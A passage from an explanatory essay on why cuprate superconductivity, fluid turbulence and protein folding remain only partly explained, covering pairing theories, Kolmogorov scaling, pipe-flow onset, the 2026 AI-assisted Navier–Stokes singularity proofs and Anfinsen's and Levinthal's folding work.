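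Physicists have struggled to establish numerically even whether the two-dimensional model superconducts. In 2020 a large collaboration concluded that its simplest version does not, at the doping levels that matter most. In 2024 an overlapping group found that the model does superconduct with a modest extra term that lets electrons also hop diagonally. *Untangling the dynamics of superconducting pairs* (Royal Holloway, July 2026) describes how the model's pairing correlations vary with frequency, but still calls the cause of pairing in the cuprates an open question. A full solution of the model would not necessarily settle that question, because the model leaves out lattice vibrations and the repulsion between electrons on different sites.

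### What binds the pairs

The most popular candidate is spin fluctuations, short-lived ripples in the alternating pattern of spins that survive after doping has destroyed the permanent pattern. Douglas Scalapino set out the case in *A Common Thread* (2012). It may seem odd that fluctuations which make electrons repel each other could also pair them, but the BCS equation for the gap allows it:

$$\Delta_{\mathbf{k}} = -\sum_{\mathbf{k}'} V_{\mathbf{k}\mathbf{k}'}\,\frac{\Delta_{\mathbf{k}'}}{2E_{\mathbf{k}'}}$$

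Here *V* is the interaction that moves a pair from momentum **k**′ to momentum **k**, and *E* is the excitation energy, which is always positive. In an ordinary superconductor *V* is negative, which cancels the minus sign, so the gap can have the same sign everywhere. Spin fluctuations make *V* positive. It is strongest between momenta that differ by π/*a* in both directions, because the spin pattern repeats every two atoms. The equation then has a solution only if the gap changes sign between such momenta. The points (π/*a*, 0) and (0, π/*a*) are one such pair, and a d-wave gap changes sign between them. Theorists used this argument to predict d-wave pairing before the experiments confirmed it.

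Philip Anderson, who had helped to repair the BCS derivation, proposed a more radical idea in 1987. In his resonating valence bond theory, superexchange already pairs neighbouring spins in the parent compound, and the material is in a quantum mixture of many pairing patterns. The pairs cannot carry a current while every site is full, but doping frees them to move. The parent compounds turned out to have a fixed pattern of alternating spins, so Anderson's state could exist only in the doped material, if at all. His followers also derived d-wave pairing, so measuring the gap's symmetry cannot distinguish the two magnetic theories. The theories differ on whether electrons pair by exchanging fluctuations over time, much as they exchange phonons in BCS theory, or through superexchange acting almost instantly.

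A minority of physicists give lattice vibrations a larger role. Müller continued to favour this view, and Alexander Alexandrov argued that electrons bind tightly together with the distortions they cause in the lattice. In 2001 Zhi-Xun Shen's group at Stanford found that electrons in several cuprates abruptly change speed at an energy close to that of a lattice vibration, so the electrons and vibrations clearly interact. Few physicists now think vibrations alone cause the pairing, but they might strengthen pairing that magnetism causes. Anderson dismissed even this contribution, comparing it to a mouse in a refrigerator that already held a mammoth and an elephant, by which he meant *U* and superexchange.

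In 2022 Séamus Davis's group at Oxford tested the superexchange theory by measuring how the density of electron pairs varied from place to place in a bismuth cuprate. The results matched a prediction by André-Marie Tremblay's group at Sherbrooke, and Davis told Quanta Magazine (2022), "I hope I have solved it". Most of the field does not consider the problem solved.

### The pseudogap and the strange metal

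Even above their transition temperatures, the cuprates behave unlike ordinary metals. As many hole-doped cuprates cool, some of their low-energy electron states disappear well before superconductivity sets in. Physicists call this partial gap the pseudogap. One hypothesis is that electrons have already paired but the pairs are not yet in step, so no supercurrent flows. Another is that a competing order, such as a regular pattern of electric charge, removes the states.

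Niu, Ortego Larrazabal and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalence of pseudogap and pairing energy in a cuprate high-temperature superconductor*, looked for electron pairs by measuring electrical noise. The noise in a current is proportional to the charge of each particle carrying it, so pairs make the current noisier. The researchers brought a fine metal tip close to a bismuth cuprate and varied the voltage. The noise rose when the voltage matched the pseudogap energy, which reached 70 thousandths of an electronvolt in places. By the BCS ratio, a gap that large would imply a transition temperature of about 460 K, but the samples' transition temperatures were between 58 and 91 K. The team concluded that the difficulty of keeping pairs in step, rather than of forming them, limits superconductivity in the cuprates. However, it made the measurements at 4.2 K and below, so they show pairs at high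 energies but not at high temperatures.

Armanno, Gingras and colleagues (2025), in *Light-induced Asymmetric Pseudogap below Tc in cuprates*, inferred nearly the opposite, that the pseudogap competes with superconductivity and is not a stage on the way to it. They hit a bismuth cuprate with a laser pulse to disrupt its superconductivity, then used a second pulse to knock electrons out and measure their energies. A superconducting gap is symmetrical about the Fermi energy, while the pseudogap is lopsided. After a strong pulse the spectrum became lopsided for one or two trillionths of a second, even though the electrons were colder than the transition temperature, and it was symmetrical again by 3.5 trillionths. A weak pulse did not do this at the same electron temperature, so heating cannot explain it. The Simons Foundation publicised the work in *Quantum Tug-of-War Limits Higher-Temperature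 Superconductivity* (2026).

The two teams studied the same compound, and Genda Gu of Brookhaven National Laboratory is an author of both papers, so different materials probably do not explain why their results conflict. Neither experiment settles what the pseudogap is, and the teams may be measuring different things under that name. Niu and colleagues concede that the gap they measured may not be exactly the one that other techniques detect, and that pairing and another order could together produce it. Armanno and colleagues find that the competition begins only once superconductivity extends over long distances, and they rely on a model fitted to the data to separate the two states.

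The other puzzle is the "strange metal". An ordinary metal's resistance levels off at low temperatures, but in some cuprates, when a magnetic field suppresses superconductivity, the resistance keeps falling in proportion to temperature down to the lowest temperatures measured. *Singular spin fluctuations in the strange-metal phase of La2-xSrxCuO4* (2026) treats spin fluctuations as a leading explanation among many, but notes that the fluctuations inferred from earlier nuclear magnetic resonance data seemed too weak at low temperatures. Neutron experiments done after that resonance work have strengthened the case for spin fluctuations. In *Critical spin fluctuations across the superconducting dome in La2-xSrxCuO4* (2025), the resistance calculated from modelled fluctuations rises linearly with temperature, though with different slopes at low and high temperatures.

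Physicists may still be missing basic facts about the materials, as they were before the Meissner effect was discovered. In October 2026 researchers from Warwick and the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility mapped the interior of one cuprate with X-rays and found a patchwork of two crystal structures with wide boundaries between them. Nearly all the theory assumes a uniform crystal, according to the chemist Mark Senn, quoted in *A 40-Year Assumption About High-Temperature Superconductors Just Fell Apart* (Nield, 2026). The team examined only one compound, at 100 K and above, so it is too early to say how much of the theory the finding affects.

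### The October 2026 claim of a mechanism

That same month the University of Bristol announced that a team it led had identified how electrons pair in the cuprates. The university's account appears in AZoM's *Thin Film Gradient Lithography Isolates Spin Fluctuation Scattering in Superconductors* (2026). The paper, published in *Nature Physics*, concerns one electron-doped family, lanthanum cerium copper oxide.

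Caitlin Duffy, Nigel Hussey and their colleagues used a thin film whose composition changed gradually along its length, so that the transition temperature fell from its maximum to zero while the amount of disorder stayed the same. They measured the resistance at many points in strong magnetic fields and isolated the part of the electron scattering that depends strongly on direction. This part had the form theorists expect from spin fluctuations, and it weakened markedly as the transition temperature fell.

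This is good evidence, because in ordinary superconductors the vibrations that scatter electrons in the normal state also bind them into pairs in the superconducting state. But it is still a correlation, and doping might weaken the scattering and the pairing for separate reasons. Hussey said the finding "solves part of the equation". Jin and colleagues had already reported a similar link in the same material (*Link between spin fluctuations and Cooper pairing in copper oxide superconductors*, 2011).

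The claim also concerns electron-doped cuprates, where it is least controversial. Xu, Guo and colleagues, in *Bogoliubov quasiparticle on the gossamer Fermi surface in electron-doped cuprates*, call spin-fluctuation pairing the prevalent belief for these compounds. Lanthanum cerium copper oxide superconducts only up to about 25 K, barely above the record that Bednorz and Müller broke. Scalapino reports that Jin and colleagues thought it especially interesting because it lacks the pseudogap that complicates hole-doped cuprates. Engineers Online's *Het mysterie van hoge-temperatuur-supergeleiding ontrafeld* (2026) limits the finding to a single family so far. The strongest claims come from the team and its university, and other specialists have had only about six weeks to respond.

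### Unexplained or partly explained?

The cuprates are still a censored case, with a lag of more than 40 years, because physicists have not agreed on an explanation for the hole-doped compounds in which the problem first arose in 1986. If they come to accept the Bristol result, it would be reasonable to count only the electron-doped family as explained.

It is nevertheless fair to call copper-oxide superconductivity partly explained. Physicists established within about a year of the discovery that the electrons pair, and within about a decade what symmetry the pairs have. BCS theory still describes much of how the pairs behave once they form. Physicists still have to explain what causes the attraction between electrons, which Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer derived from lattice vibrations for earlier superconductors. They also have to explain the normal state, which is much stranger than that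 of mercury.

The delay has persisted despite extensive research. Physicists commonly put the number of papers on the cuprates above 100,000, an informal figure that includes work on wires and films as well as on the mechanism. About 20 years after the discovery, the experimentalist Laura Greene told APS that she was not worried, since some very smart people had needed almost 50 years to get from the discovery of superconductivity to BCS. The actual gap was 46 years, which the cuprates will reach in 2032, although their researchers had quantum mechanics and BCS theory from the start.

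## Turbulence: known equations, incomplete explanation

Turbulence is the irregular, swirling motion of a fast-moving fluid, such as the air behind a lorry or water from a fully open tap. Since the middle of the 19th century, physicists have been confident that their equations for ordinary fluids contain everything that matters, whereas they are unsure whether the Hubbard model does so for cuprates. Engineers use the fluid equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. But nobody has derived from them the statistical regularities that turbulent flows share.

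### The equations and Reynolds's pipes

Claude-Louis Navier derived the equations in 1822, and George Gabriel Stokes put them on a firmer footing in 1845. For a fluid of constant density they are

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}}{\partial t} + (\mathbf{u}\cdot\nabla)\mathbf{u} = -\frac{1}{\rho}\nabla p + \nu\nabla^2\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{f}, \qquad \nabla\cdot\mathbf{u} = 0$$

**u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ρ is the density, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction, divided by its density), and **f** is any outside force per unit mass. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid. The left side is the parcel's acceleration, which arises because the flow changes over time and because the parcel moves to places where the velocity is different. The right side contains the forces. Pressure pushes the parcel towards lower pressure, and viscosity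 drags it towards the average velocity of its surroundings. The second equation requires as much fluid to enter any region as leaves it.

In 1883 Osborne Reynolds, an engineer in Manchester, published the experiment with which most accounts of turbulence start. He let water run out of a tank through a glass tube and released a thin stream of dye at the tube's flared mouth. At low speeds the dye formed a straight line along the whole tube, a sign of what is now called laminar flow. Above a certain speed, the dye stayed in a line for some distance and then abruptly mixed with the surrounding water. When Reynolds lit the tube with an electric spark, he saw that the apparently even colour consisted of distinct curls.

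Reynolds varied the width of the tube and the temperature of the water, which changes its viscosity. He found that the type of flow depended on a single number, now named after him:

$$Re = \frac{UD}{\nu}$$

*U* is the average speed and *D* is the diameter of the tube. The Reynolds number is roughly the ratio of the term (**u**·∇)**u**, which is about *U*²/*D*, to the viscous term, which is about ν*U*/*D*². Water moving at 10 centimetres per second through a pipe 2 centimetres wide has a Reynolds number of about 2,000.

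The Reynolds number at which flow became turbulent depended on how much the water was disturbed. With very still water and a smooth inlet, Reynolds could keep the flow laminar up to about 13,000, and later experimenters reached 100,000. If he disturbed the water at the inlet, eddies persisted above about 2,000 and died out below that. He had the right equations and a precise, repeatable observation, but he could not derive the observation from the equations.

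### Why the equations are not enough

Most of the difficulty comes from the term (**u**·∇)**u**, in which the velocity multiplies its own rate of change in space. This makes the equations nonlinear, so adding two solutions together does not generally give a third. The term also creates motion on smaller scales. Suppose the velocity along a line is *u* = sin(*kx*). Then

$$u\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial x} = k\sin(kx)\cos(kx) = \frac{k}{2}\sin(2kx)$$

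which is a wave half as long as the original. The new wave combines with the old one to make shorter waves still. This continues down to waves so short that viscosity, whose effect grows as *k*², damps them as fast as they form.

A turbulent flow therefore contains eddies of many sizes at once, which in the atmosphere range from a kilometre or more down to about a millimetre. Eddies of each size exchange energy with those slightly larger and smaller, so fluid dynamicists cannot concentrate on a few sizes and assume that everything else stays the same, as Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer could with the few electrons near the Fermi surface. Perturbation theory does not help much either, because at high Reynolds numbers the nonlinear term is too large to treat as a small correction.

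Turbulent flows are also sensitive to initial conditions. Two flows that start almost identically soon differ in every detail, so an explanation of turbulence has to be about averages. Reynolds averaged the equations in 1895 and encountered what physicists now call the closure problem. If the velocity at some point is 1 for half the time and 3 for the other half, its mean is 2, but the mean of its square is 5, not 4. The equation for the mean velocity therefore contains the mean square of the fluctuations, a new unknown. An equation for that quantity contains the mean of a product of three fluctuations, and so on, so there are always more unknowns than equations. Engineers close the equations with approximations that they adjust to fit experiments. These work well enough to design aeroplanes, but they rely on measurements of the effect of turbulence instead of deriving it from the equations.

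### Kolmogorov's 1941 theory

The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov avoided the closure problem by asking what the statistics of small eddies could depend on. He started from the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson's 1922 account, in which large eddies break up into smaller ones, passing their energy down to the scale where viscosity turns it into heat. In a steady flow, energy must pass through every intermediate size at the same rate per unit mass, ε. Kolmogorov assumed that only ε and eddy size determine the statistics of eddies much smaller than the whole flow but much larger than those that viscosity destroys.

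The rest is a matter of units. Let *k* be the wavenumber, which is 2π divided by an eddy's size, and let *E(k)* be the kinetic energy per unit mass at each wavenumber. Energy per unit mass has units of m²/s², and dividing by a wavenumber (1/m) gives *E(k)* units of m³/s². The rate ε has units of m²/s³. If *E(k)* depends on nothing else, it must have the form *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>*k*<sup>*b*</sup>, where *C* is a pure number, and the units must match:

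$$\mathrm{m}^{3}\,\mathrm{s}^{-2} = \mathrm{m}^{2a-b}\,\mathrm{s}^{-3a}$$

The seconds give *a* = 2/3. The metres then give 4/3 − *b* = 3, so *b* = −5/3, and

$$E(k) = C\,\varepsilon^{2/3}k^{-5/3}$$

Kolmogorov's student Alexander Obukhov published this version of the law in the same year that Kolmogorov published an equivalent one for differences in velocity. The value of *C* cannot be derived from dimensional analysis, but it is about 1.5 in experiments. The most convincing early test came in 1962, when Harold Grant, Robert Stewart and Antony Moilliet published measurements from a tidal channel off British Columbia with a Reynolds number above 100 million. Their data followed the −5/3 law over a wide range of sizes, and researchers have since found the same slope in wind tunnels, jets and the atmosphere.

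The theory also shows how fast predictions fail. An eddy of size *r* has a typical speed of (ε*r*)<sup>1/3</sup>, so it turns over in a time proportional to *r*<sup>2/3</sup>. Halving the size multiplies that time by 0.63. Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that an error in small eddies spreads to eddies twice as large in about one turnover time, then to the next size up. The error would so reach the largest eddies within about 2.7 of their turnover times (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …), however small the eddies where it began. More detailed measurements therefore soon add little to how far ahead one can forecast.

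### Intermittency

Kolmogorov's theory is only approximately right. It treats ε, the rate of energy loss, as the same everywhere, but Lev Landau objected within a few years that it must vary from place to place. In 1949 George Batchelor and Alan Townsend found that the smallest motions in a wind tunnel came in bursts with calmer stretches between them, a pattern physicists call intermittency.

To measure it, they take the difference in velocity δ*u* between two points a distance *r* apart, raise it to a power *p* and average over many pairs of points. By the same reasoning about units, the average should vary as

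$$\langle |\delta u|^p \rangle \propto (\varepsilon r)^{p/3}$$

For *p* = 2 the predicted exponent is 0.67 and the measured one is about 0.70, so the error is hard to see in the energy spectrum. Higher powers give more weight to rare, large differences. For *p* = 6 the theory predicts an exponent of 2, but Fabien Anselmet and colleagues measured about 1.8 in 1984, and later work has found similar values. The discrepancy grows as the points get closer. When *r* shrinks by a factor of 1,000, the average should fall by a factor of 10<sup>6</sup>, but it falls by only about 10<sup>5.4</sup>, which leaves it about four times larger than predicted.

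Kolmogorov proposed a correction in 1962, and theorists have since offered many others. A formula that Zhen-Su She and Emmanuel Leveque published in 1994 gives 1.78 for the sixth power, which closely matches experiments. But it rests on assumptions about the shape and strength of the most intense eddies, which they did not derive from the Navier–Stokes equations, and rival formulas fit most of the data about as well. By the definitions used for the other cases, physicists recognized intermittency as an anomaly in 1949 and have not yet explained it, so it is a censored case with an age of 77 years.

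### How turbulence takes hold in a pipe

Researchers made more progress on Reynolds's own puzzle, the speed at which turbulence begins to sustain itself in a pipe. The usual way to find such a threshold is to add a tiny disturbance to the laminar flow and calculate when it starts to grow. This method gives no threshold for a pipe, because in calculations tiny disturbances die away at every Reynolds number tried so far. Turbulence needs a disturbance of finite size to start, which is why Reynolds's result depended on how still the water was.

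At Reynolds numbers near 2,000, turbulence in a pipe occurs in patches called puffs, each roughly 20 pipe diameters long, which travel downstream with laminar flow between them. Experimenters found that puffs disappear at random, much like radioactive atoms decaying, so a puff's chance of disappearing in the next second does not depend on its age. In the 2000s they disagreed over whether the average lifetime became infinite at some Reynolds number (estimates were 1,750 and 1,870) or only grew extremely fast as the Reynolds number increased. The second view won out, but it was then unclear how turbulence could last if every puff eventually disappears.

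Kerstin Avila, Björn Hof and colleagues found the answer in *The Onset of Turbulence in Pipe Flow* (2011). Puffs can also split in two. As the Reynolds number rises, puffs take longer to die and less time to split, on average. Once they split faster than they die, turbulence spreads faster than it disappears, much as an infection persists if each patient infects more than one other person. The two average times are equal at a Reynolds number of 2,040 ± 10.

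The measurement was hard because both processes are very slow near the crossing point. A typical puff there lasts about 20 million times as long as the water takes to move one pipe diameter. In the researchers' pipe, which was 4 millimetres wide, a puff would travel about 80 kilometres before dying or splitting, but the pipe was only 15 metres long. The researchers therefore sent very large numbers of puffs down it and counted the small fraction that died or split on the way. Because a puff's chance of dying or splitting each second is constant, they could calculate the average times from these counts. They also used computer simulations.

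The result came 128 years after Reynolds's paper and required no new law of physics. Researchers needed very precise control of the flow, and they had to ask how patches of turbulence multiply instead of when the laminar state becomes unstable. The result explains why there is a threshold, but it is not a full theory. The threshold's value, 2,040, comes from experiments and simulations because nobody can calculate it analytically.

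### Simulating every eddy

Direct numerical simulation solves the Navier–Stokes equations on a grid fine enough to capture the smallest eddies, so their effects don't have to be approximated. Researchers can record the velocity and pressure at every point and rerun the simulation as often as they like. Deep learning researchers have the same full observability.

The cost follows from Kolmogorov's theory. The smallest eddies have a size η that depends only on ν and ε, and the only combination of those two with units of length is (ν³/ε)<sup>1/4</sup>. Large eddies of size *L* and speed *U* lose their energy at a rate of roughly *U*³/*L*. Putting this in for ε gives

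$$\frac{L}{\eta} \sim \left(\frac{UL}{\nu}\right)^{3/4} = Re^{3/4}, \qquad \text{grid points} \sim \left(\frac{L}{\eta}\right)^3 \sim Re^{9/4}$$

A tenfold increase in the Reynolds number requires about 180 times as many points and more time steps, so the total work goes up about a thousandfold.

In 1972 Steven Orszag and George Patterson simulated turbulence in a box with 32 points along each edge, or 32,768 in all. In 2025 Pui-Kuen Yeung and colleagues described a simulation with 32,768 points along each edge, or about 35 trillion. A single snapshot of its velocity field takes up about 420 terabytes, so keeping all the data is impractical. Simulating the flow over an airliner's wing, at a Reynolds number of around 50 million, would take on the order of 10<sup>17</sup> points.

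Simulations have produced explanations, partly because they allow experiments that no laboratory could do. In 1999 Javier Jiménez and Alfredo Pinelli used simulations to damp the long streaks of fast and slow fluid that form near a wall. The turbulence died out, which showed that the streaks are essential to the cycle that sustains it. For intermittency, simulations have mostly confirmed the measured exponents and made them more precise. A complete record of a turbulent flow makes it easy to check a proposed law, but no one has found a derivation in more than 50 years of having such records.

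### The singularity proofs of 2026

Mathematicians have also long asked whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations always stays smooth. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalized sense, but he could not rule out a singularity, in which the speed at some point grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the smoothness question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

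On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a singularity can occur. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and a smooth outside force that sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and stretches into an ever thinner thread, speeding up as it shrinks, while the total energy stays finite. Almost any motion satisfies the equations if one can choose the force **f** afterwards to make the two sides balance, but it is difficult to keep **f** smooth. In OpenAI's construction the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force needed to balance the equations is smooth.

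OpenAI began the work on 1 September with an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. Nearly 100 copies of the model, working together as agents, first spent about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. They found a singularity that forms without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text). According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

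GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, and to verify it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) guesses that people would have needed 132,800 hours to do the same for the 166-page paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Hansen, 2026) objects that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof does not depend on the written one, but the mismatch is a problem for mathematicians who want to learn from the paper why the theorem is true.

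Many experts regarded the finely tuned force as a loophole in the wording of the problem. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper, written with heavy use of AI, on flow with no outside force. Terence Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians had expected the paper's strategy might work. A computer finds an approximate solution that repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales, and a rigorous argument then shows that an exact solution lies close by.

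The public proof of this second result is still incomplete. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the accompanying Lean proof runs to roughly 600,000 lines but assumes that a particular numerical profile exists. Buckmaster and Alpöge withheld the file meant to establish this, saying they would release it soon. It was still unpublished on 29 November, according to *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026). Lean has therefore verified that the singularity follows if the profile exists, but outsiders cannot yet check that it does.

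### Why the proofs leave the statistics unexplained

To prove that singularities can form, mathematicians need only one flow that breaks down, and they can choose it as carefully as they like. The statistics of turbulence, however, are puzzling because almost any strong disturbance at a high Reynolds number leads to much the same spectrum and exponents. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that many people believe singularities exist but are unstable, "so we never see them". If so, a small error in the starting conditions would be enough to prevent one. Physicists also don't expect the speed of real water to become infinite, since the equations treat a fluid as continuous and would fail at the scale of molecules.

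The companion paper on the Euler equations shows how specialized such flows are. In *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations*, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu (2026) add a series of ever shorter waves around one point, each growing by drawing on the velocity gradient of the one before. This is a little like Richardson's picture of energy passing to smaller eddies, except that in constructions of this kind the short waves hardly affect the long ones, as Tao (2026) explained when earlier results on forced flow were released. In real turbulence, large and small eddies affect each other, which is much of the reason their statistics are hard to calculate.

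*Cascade mechanisms for Navier-Stokes blow-up* (Cheskidov, Dai and Palasek, 2026) connects singularities and energy cascades more directly, using models that reduce all the eddies of a given size to a single number. But the researchers choose the degree of intermittency in these models in advance, while a theory of turbulence would have to predict it.

Singularities might matter to physicists because of how turbulent flows lose energy. Measurements suggest that as viscosity is made smaller and smaller, a turbulent flow keeps losing energy at about the same rate. A smooth flow with no viscosity loses no energy, so Lars Onsager proposed in 1949 that the flow in the limit of zero viscosity must be too rough for the usual rules of calculus to apply. The Euler result proves that a smooth flow without viscosity can become singular. However, that flow stays smooth and conserves its energy until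 it becomes singular, and nobody has shown that ordinary turbulence becomes rough in the same way.

Two-dimensional flow suggests that settling the question of smoothness may not be enough to explain turbulence. Mathematicians proved decades ago that smooth two-dimensional flows stay smooth forever, with or without viscosity, but physicists still cannot derive the full statistics of two-dimensional turbulence from the equations.

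## Protein folding: prediction before full explanation

Proteins are chains of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Most chains fold by themselves into a particular three-dimensional shape, the native structure, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. As with turbulence, scientists know the laws that govern the parts, in this case the forces between atoms. Since 2020 they have also had a neural network that predicts most native structures from the amino acid sequence, but they still cannot explain how a given chain reaches its shape.

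Biologists first saw the folded shape of a protein in 1958, when John Kendrew's group published a blurred X-ray picture of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. They had expected something regular and found a tangle with no symmetry. *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On* (Dill and MacCallum, 2012) traces the folding problem to this picture and divides it into three questions: how the sequence determines the shape, how the chain folds so fast, and how to compute the shape from the sequence.

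### What determines the shape

Christian Anfinsen's group at the US National Institutes of Health answered the first question in outline with experiments on ribonuclease, an enzyme from the cow's pancreas. Eight of the 124 amino acids in its chain are cysteines, whose sulphur atoms bond in pairs and fasten the chain to itself in four places. The first cysteine can pair with any of seven others, the next free one with any of five, and the next with any of three, so there are 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 possible sets of bonds. The working enzyme has only one of them.

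Anfinsen, Haber and colleagues (1961), in *The Kinetics of Formation of Native Ribonuclease During Oxidation of the Reduced Polypeptide Chain*, unfolded the enzyme ribonuclease with concentrated urea and broke its sulphur bonds with mercaptoethanol. They then removed both substances and left the loose chains in air, where oxygen allowed the bonds to form again. Over several hours the enzyme regained nearly all its native properties. But it still had hardly any activity when about half the free sulphur groups had bonded, which suggested that the first bonds were mostly wrong and that the chains later exchanged them for the right ones.

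Anfinsen's Nobel lecture, *Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (Anfinsen, 1973), describes a second, clearer experiment. His group let the bonds form while urea kept the chains from folding. The scrambled product had about 1% of the normal activity, roughly what one would expect if one molecule in 105 had the right bonds by chance. The group then removed the urea and added a little mercaptoethanol, which let the bonds break and re-form, and the mixture turned into normal ribonuclease. The test tube contained no cell or template, so the information about the shape must have been in the chain.

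Anfinsen's explanation, the "thermodynamic hypothesis", was that a protein in its normal surroundings takes the shape that gives the whole system the lowest free energy. Free energy combines energy with disorder, and systems at a fixed temperature tend to minimize it. On this hypothesis, a protein's sequence determines its shape. Insulin is an exception because cells make it as one longer chain and cut out a piece after it has folded. An enzyme that repairs scrambled ribonuclease by reshuffling its bonds scrambles insulin instead, because the remaining pieces no longer contain all the information needed to fold correctly.

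Gambardella, Notari and colleagues (2022), in *The Anfinsen Dogma*, repeated the ribonuclease experiments and found that textbooks overstate the result of the first one. Air alone restored at most 49% of the activity, while adding a trace of mercaptoethanol raised this to 82%. They suspect that Anfinsen's samples still contained a little mercaptoethanol. His main conclusion still holds, since the chains do fold into the right shape once they can swap wrong bonds for right ones.

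Anfinsen's result left open which features of a sequence produce which shape. Biologists know the main forces, especially the tendency of oily amino acids to gather in the interior, away from water. But they have no general rules for reading a structure from a sequence. In *How Do Proteins Fold?*, Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) contrast proteins with RNA, whose units pair by simple rules. Most of the energy in folded RNA comes from this local pairing, so biologists can work out the local structures first and then how they pack together. In a protein, the stability of each local structure depends strongly on the rest of the molecule, so this two-step calculation doesn't work.

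### Levinthal's paradox

In 1968 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal asked how a protein chain could find its native structure. In *How to Fold Graciously* (Levinthal, 1969), he estimated that a protein of 150 amino acids has 10<sup>300</sup> possible configurations but could try at most about 10<sup>8</sup> of them in the few seconds it takes to fold.

The usual version of the argument uses smaller numbers. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, take a chain of 101 amino acids joined by 100 bonds, each with three possible states. The chain then has 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, configurations. If it tries 10<sup>13</sup> of them every second, which is about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> a year, it needs

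$$\frac{5\times10^{47}}{3\times10^{20}\ \text{per year}} \approx 10^{27}\ \text{years}$$

to try them all. The universe is about 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> years old. Real proteins fold in anything from microseconds to hours, according to *Life in Phases*.

The argument shows that folding cannot be a blind search. Levinthal did not think it was one, and suggested that local interactions form quickly and guide the rest of the chain. Zwanzig and his colleagues showed how little guidance is needed. In their model each bond is either correct or incorrect and switches between the two at random, independently of the others. An incorrect bond costs an extra energy *U*. The average time τ before all *N* bonds are correct at once is approximately

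$$\tau \approx \frac{(1+K)^N}{Nk_0}, \qquad K = \frac{k_0}{k_1} = \nu e^{-U/kT}$$

Here *k*<sub>0</sub> is the rate at which a correct bond becomes incorrect, *k*<sub>1</sub> is the rate of the reverse change, ν is the number of incorrect states, and *kT* is the typical energy of thermal motion. The researchers set *N* to 100, ν to 2 and *k*<sub>1</sub> to 10<sup>9</sup> per second.

With no energy penalty, *K* is 2, the top of the fraction is 3<sup>100</sup>, and the search takes far longer than the age of the universe. With a penalty of 2*kT*, *K* falls to 2e<sup>−2</sup>, or 0.27, and the top falls to 1.27<sup>100</sup>, about 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup>. Dividing that by *Nk*<sub>0</sub>, about 2.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> per second, gives a search time of about one second. The penalty makes each bond correct 79% of the time instead of 33%, which raises the chance that all 100 are correct at once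 from one in 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> to about one in 25 billion.

This removes the paradox, but the model assumes that each bond is biased towards its correct state. In a real protein, that bias has to come from interactions across the whole chain, and a random sequence might well not have one. Zwanzig and his colleagues did not expect their model to be directly useful for studying particular proteins.

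### The folding funnel

The funnel picture extends the same idea to whole chains. Each possible shape of a chain is a point on a surface, and the height of the surface at that point is the shape's energy. A chain has a vast number of open, disordered shapes, all high in energy, but few compact shapes with low energy. The surface therefore narrows towards the bottom like a funnel, with the native structure at its lowest point. A chain jostled by thermal motion tends to drift downhill wherever it starts, and two molecules of the same protein may take different routes.

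Ken Dill introduced the term "funnel" in 1987, and several groups developed the theory in the 1990s. In 1997, Martin Karplus reported in *The Levinthal paradox* that biologists no longer pictured folding as a random search. They also did not have to assume that each protein follows a special pathway, because a bias towards the native state allows many routes.

The funnel explains why folding can be fast, but not how a particular protein folds. Dill himself wrote with MacCallum in 2012 that the field was "still missing a 'folding mechanism'", meaning a general principle that would predict the folding routes and rates of different proteins before anyone measured them. They added that the funnel idea had not yet improved computer searches enough, since a surface that is smooth at a large scale can be rough at a small one.

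### Observing how proteins fold

Experimenters have had trouble observing the folding route because folding is fast and happens inside a crowded molecule. They developed methods such as heating a solution abruptly with a laser and measuring how the proteins respond. Many small proteins turned out to fold in a single all-or-none step with no detectable intermediates. According to *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding, Function*, this finding challenged the older view that a chain assembles itself piece by piece.

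Other experiments support a fixed order. Hydrogen atoms in a protein's backbone exchange with those in the surrounding water, but folded regions are protected. Experimenters can tell which regions folded first by labelling the protein or the water with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and stopping the process at different times. Bustamante and colleagues report that two proteins, cytochrome c and ribonuclease H, formed the same intermediates in the same order. Walter Englander and others concluded that proteins fold in units of about 20 to 30 amino acids, which they named "foldons". But the method averages over many molecules, so it does not prove that every molecule takes the same route.

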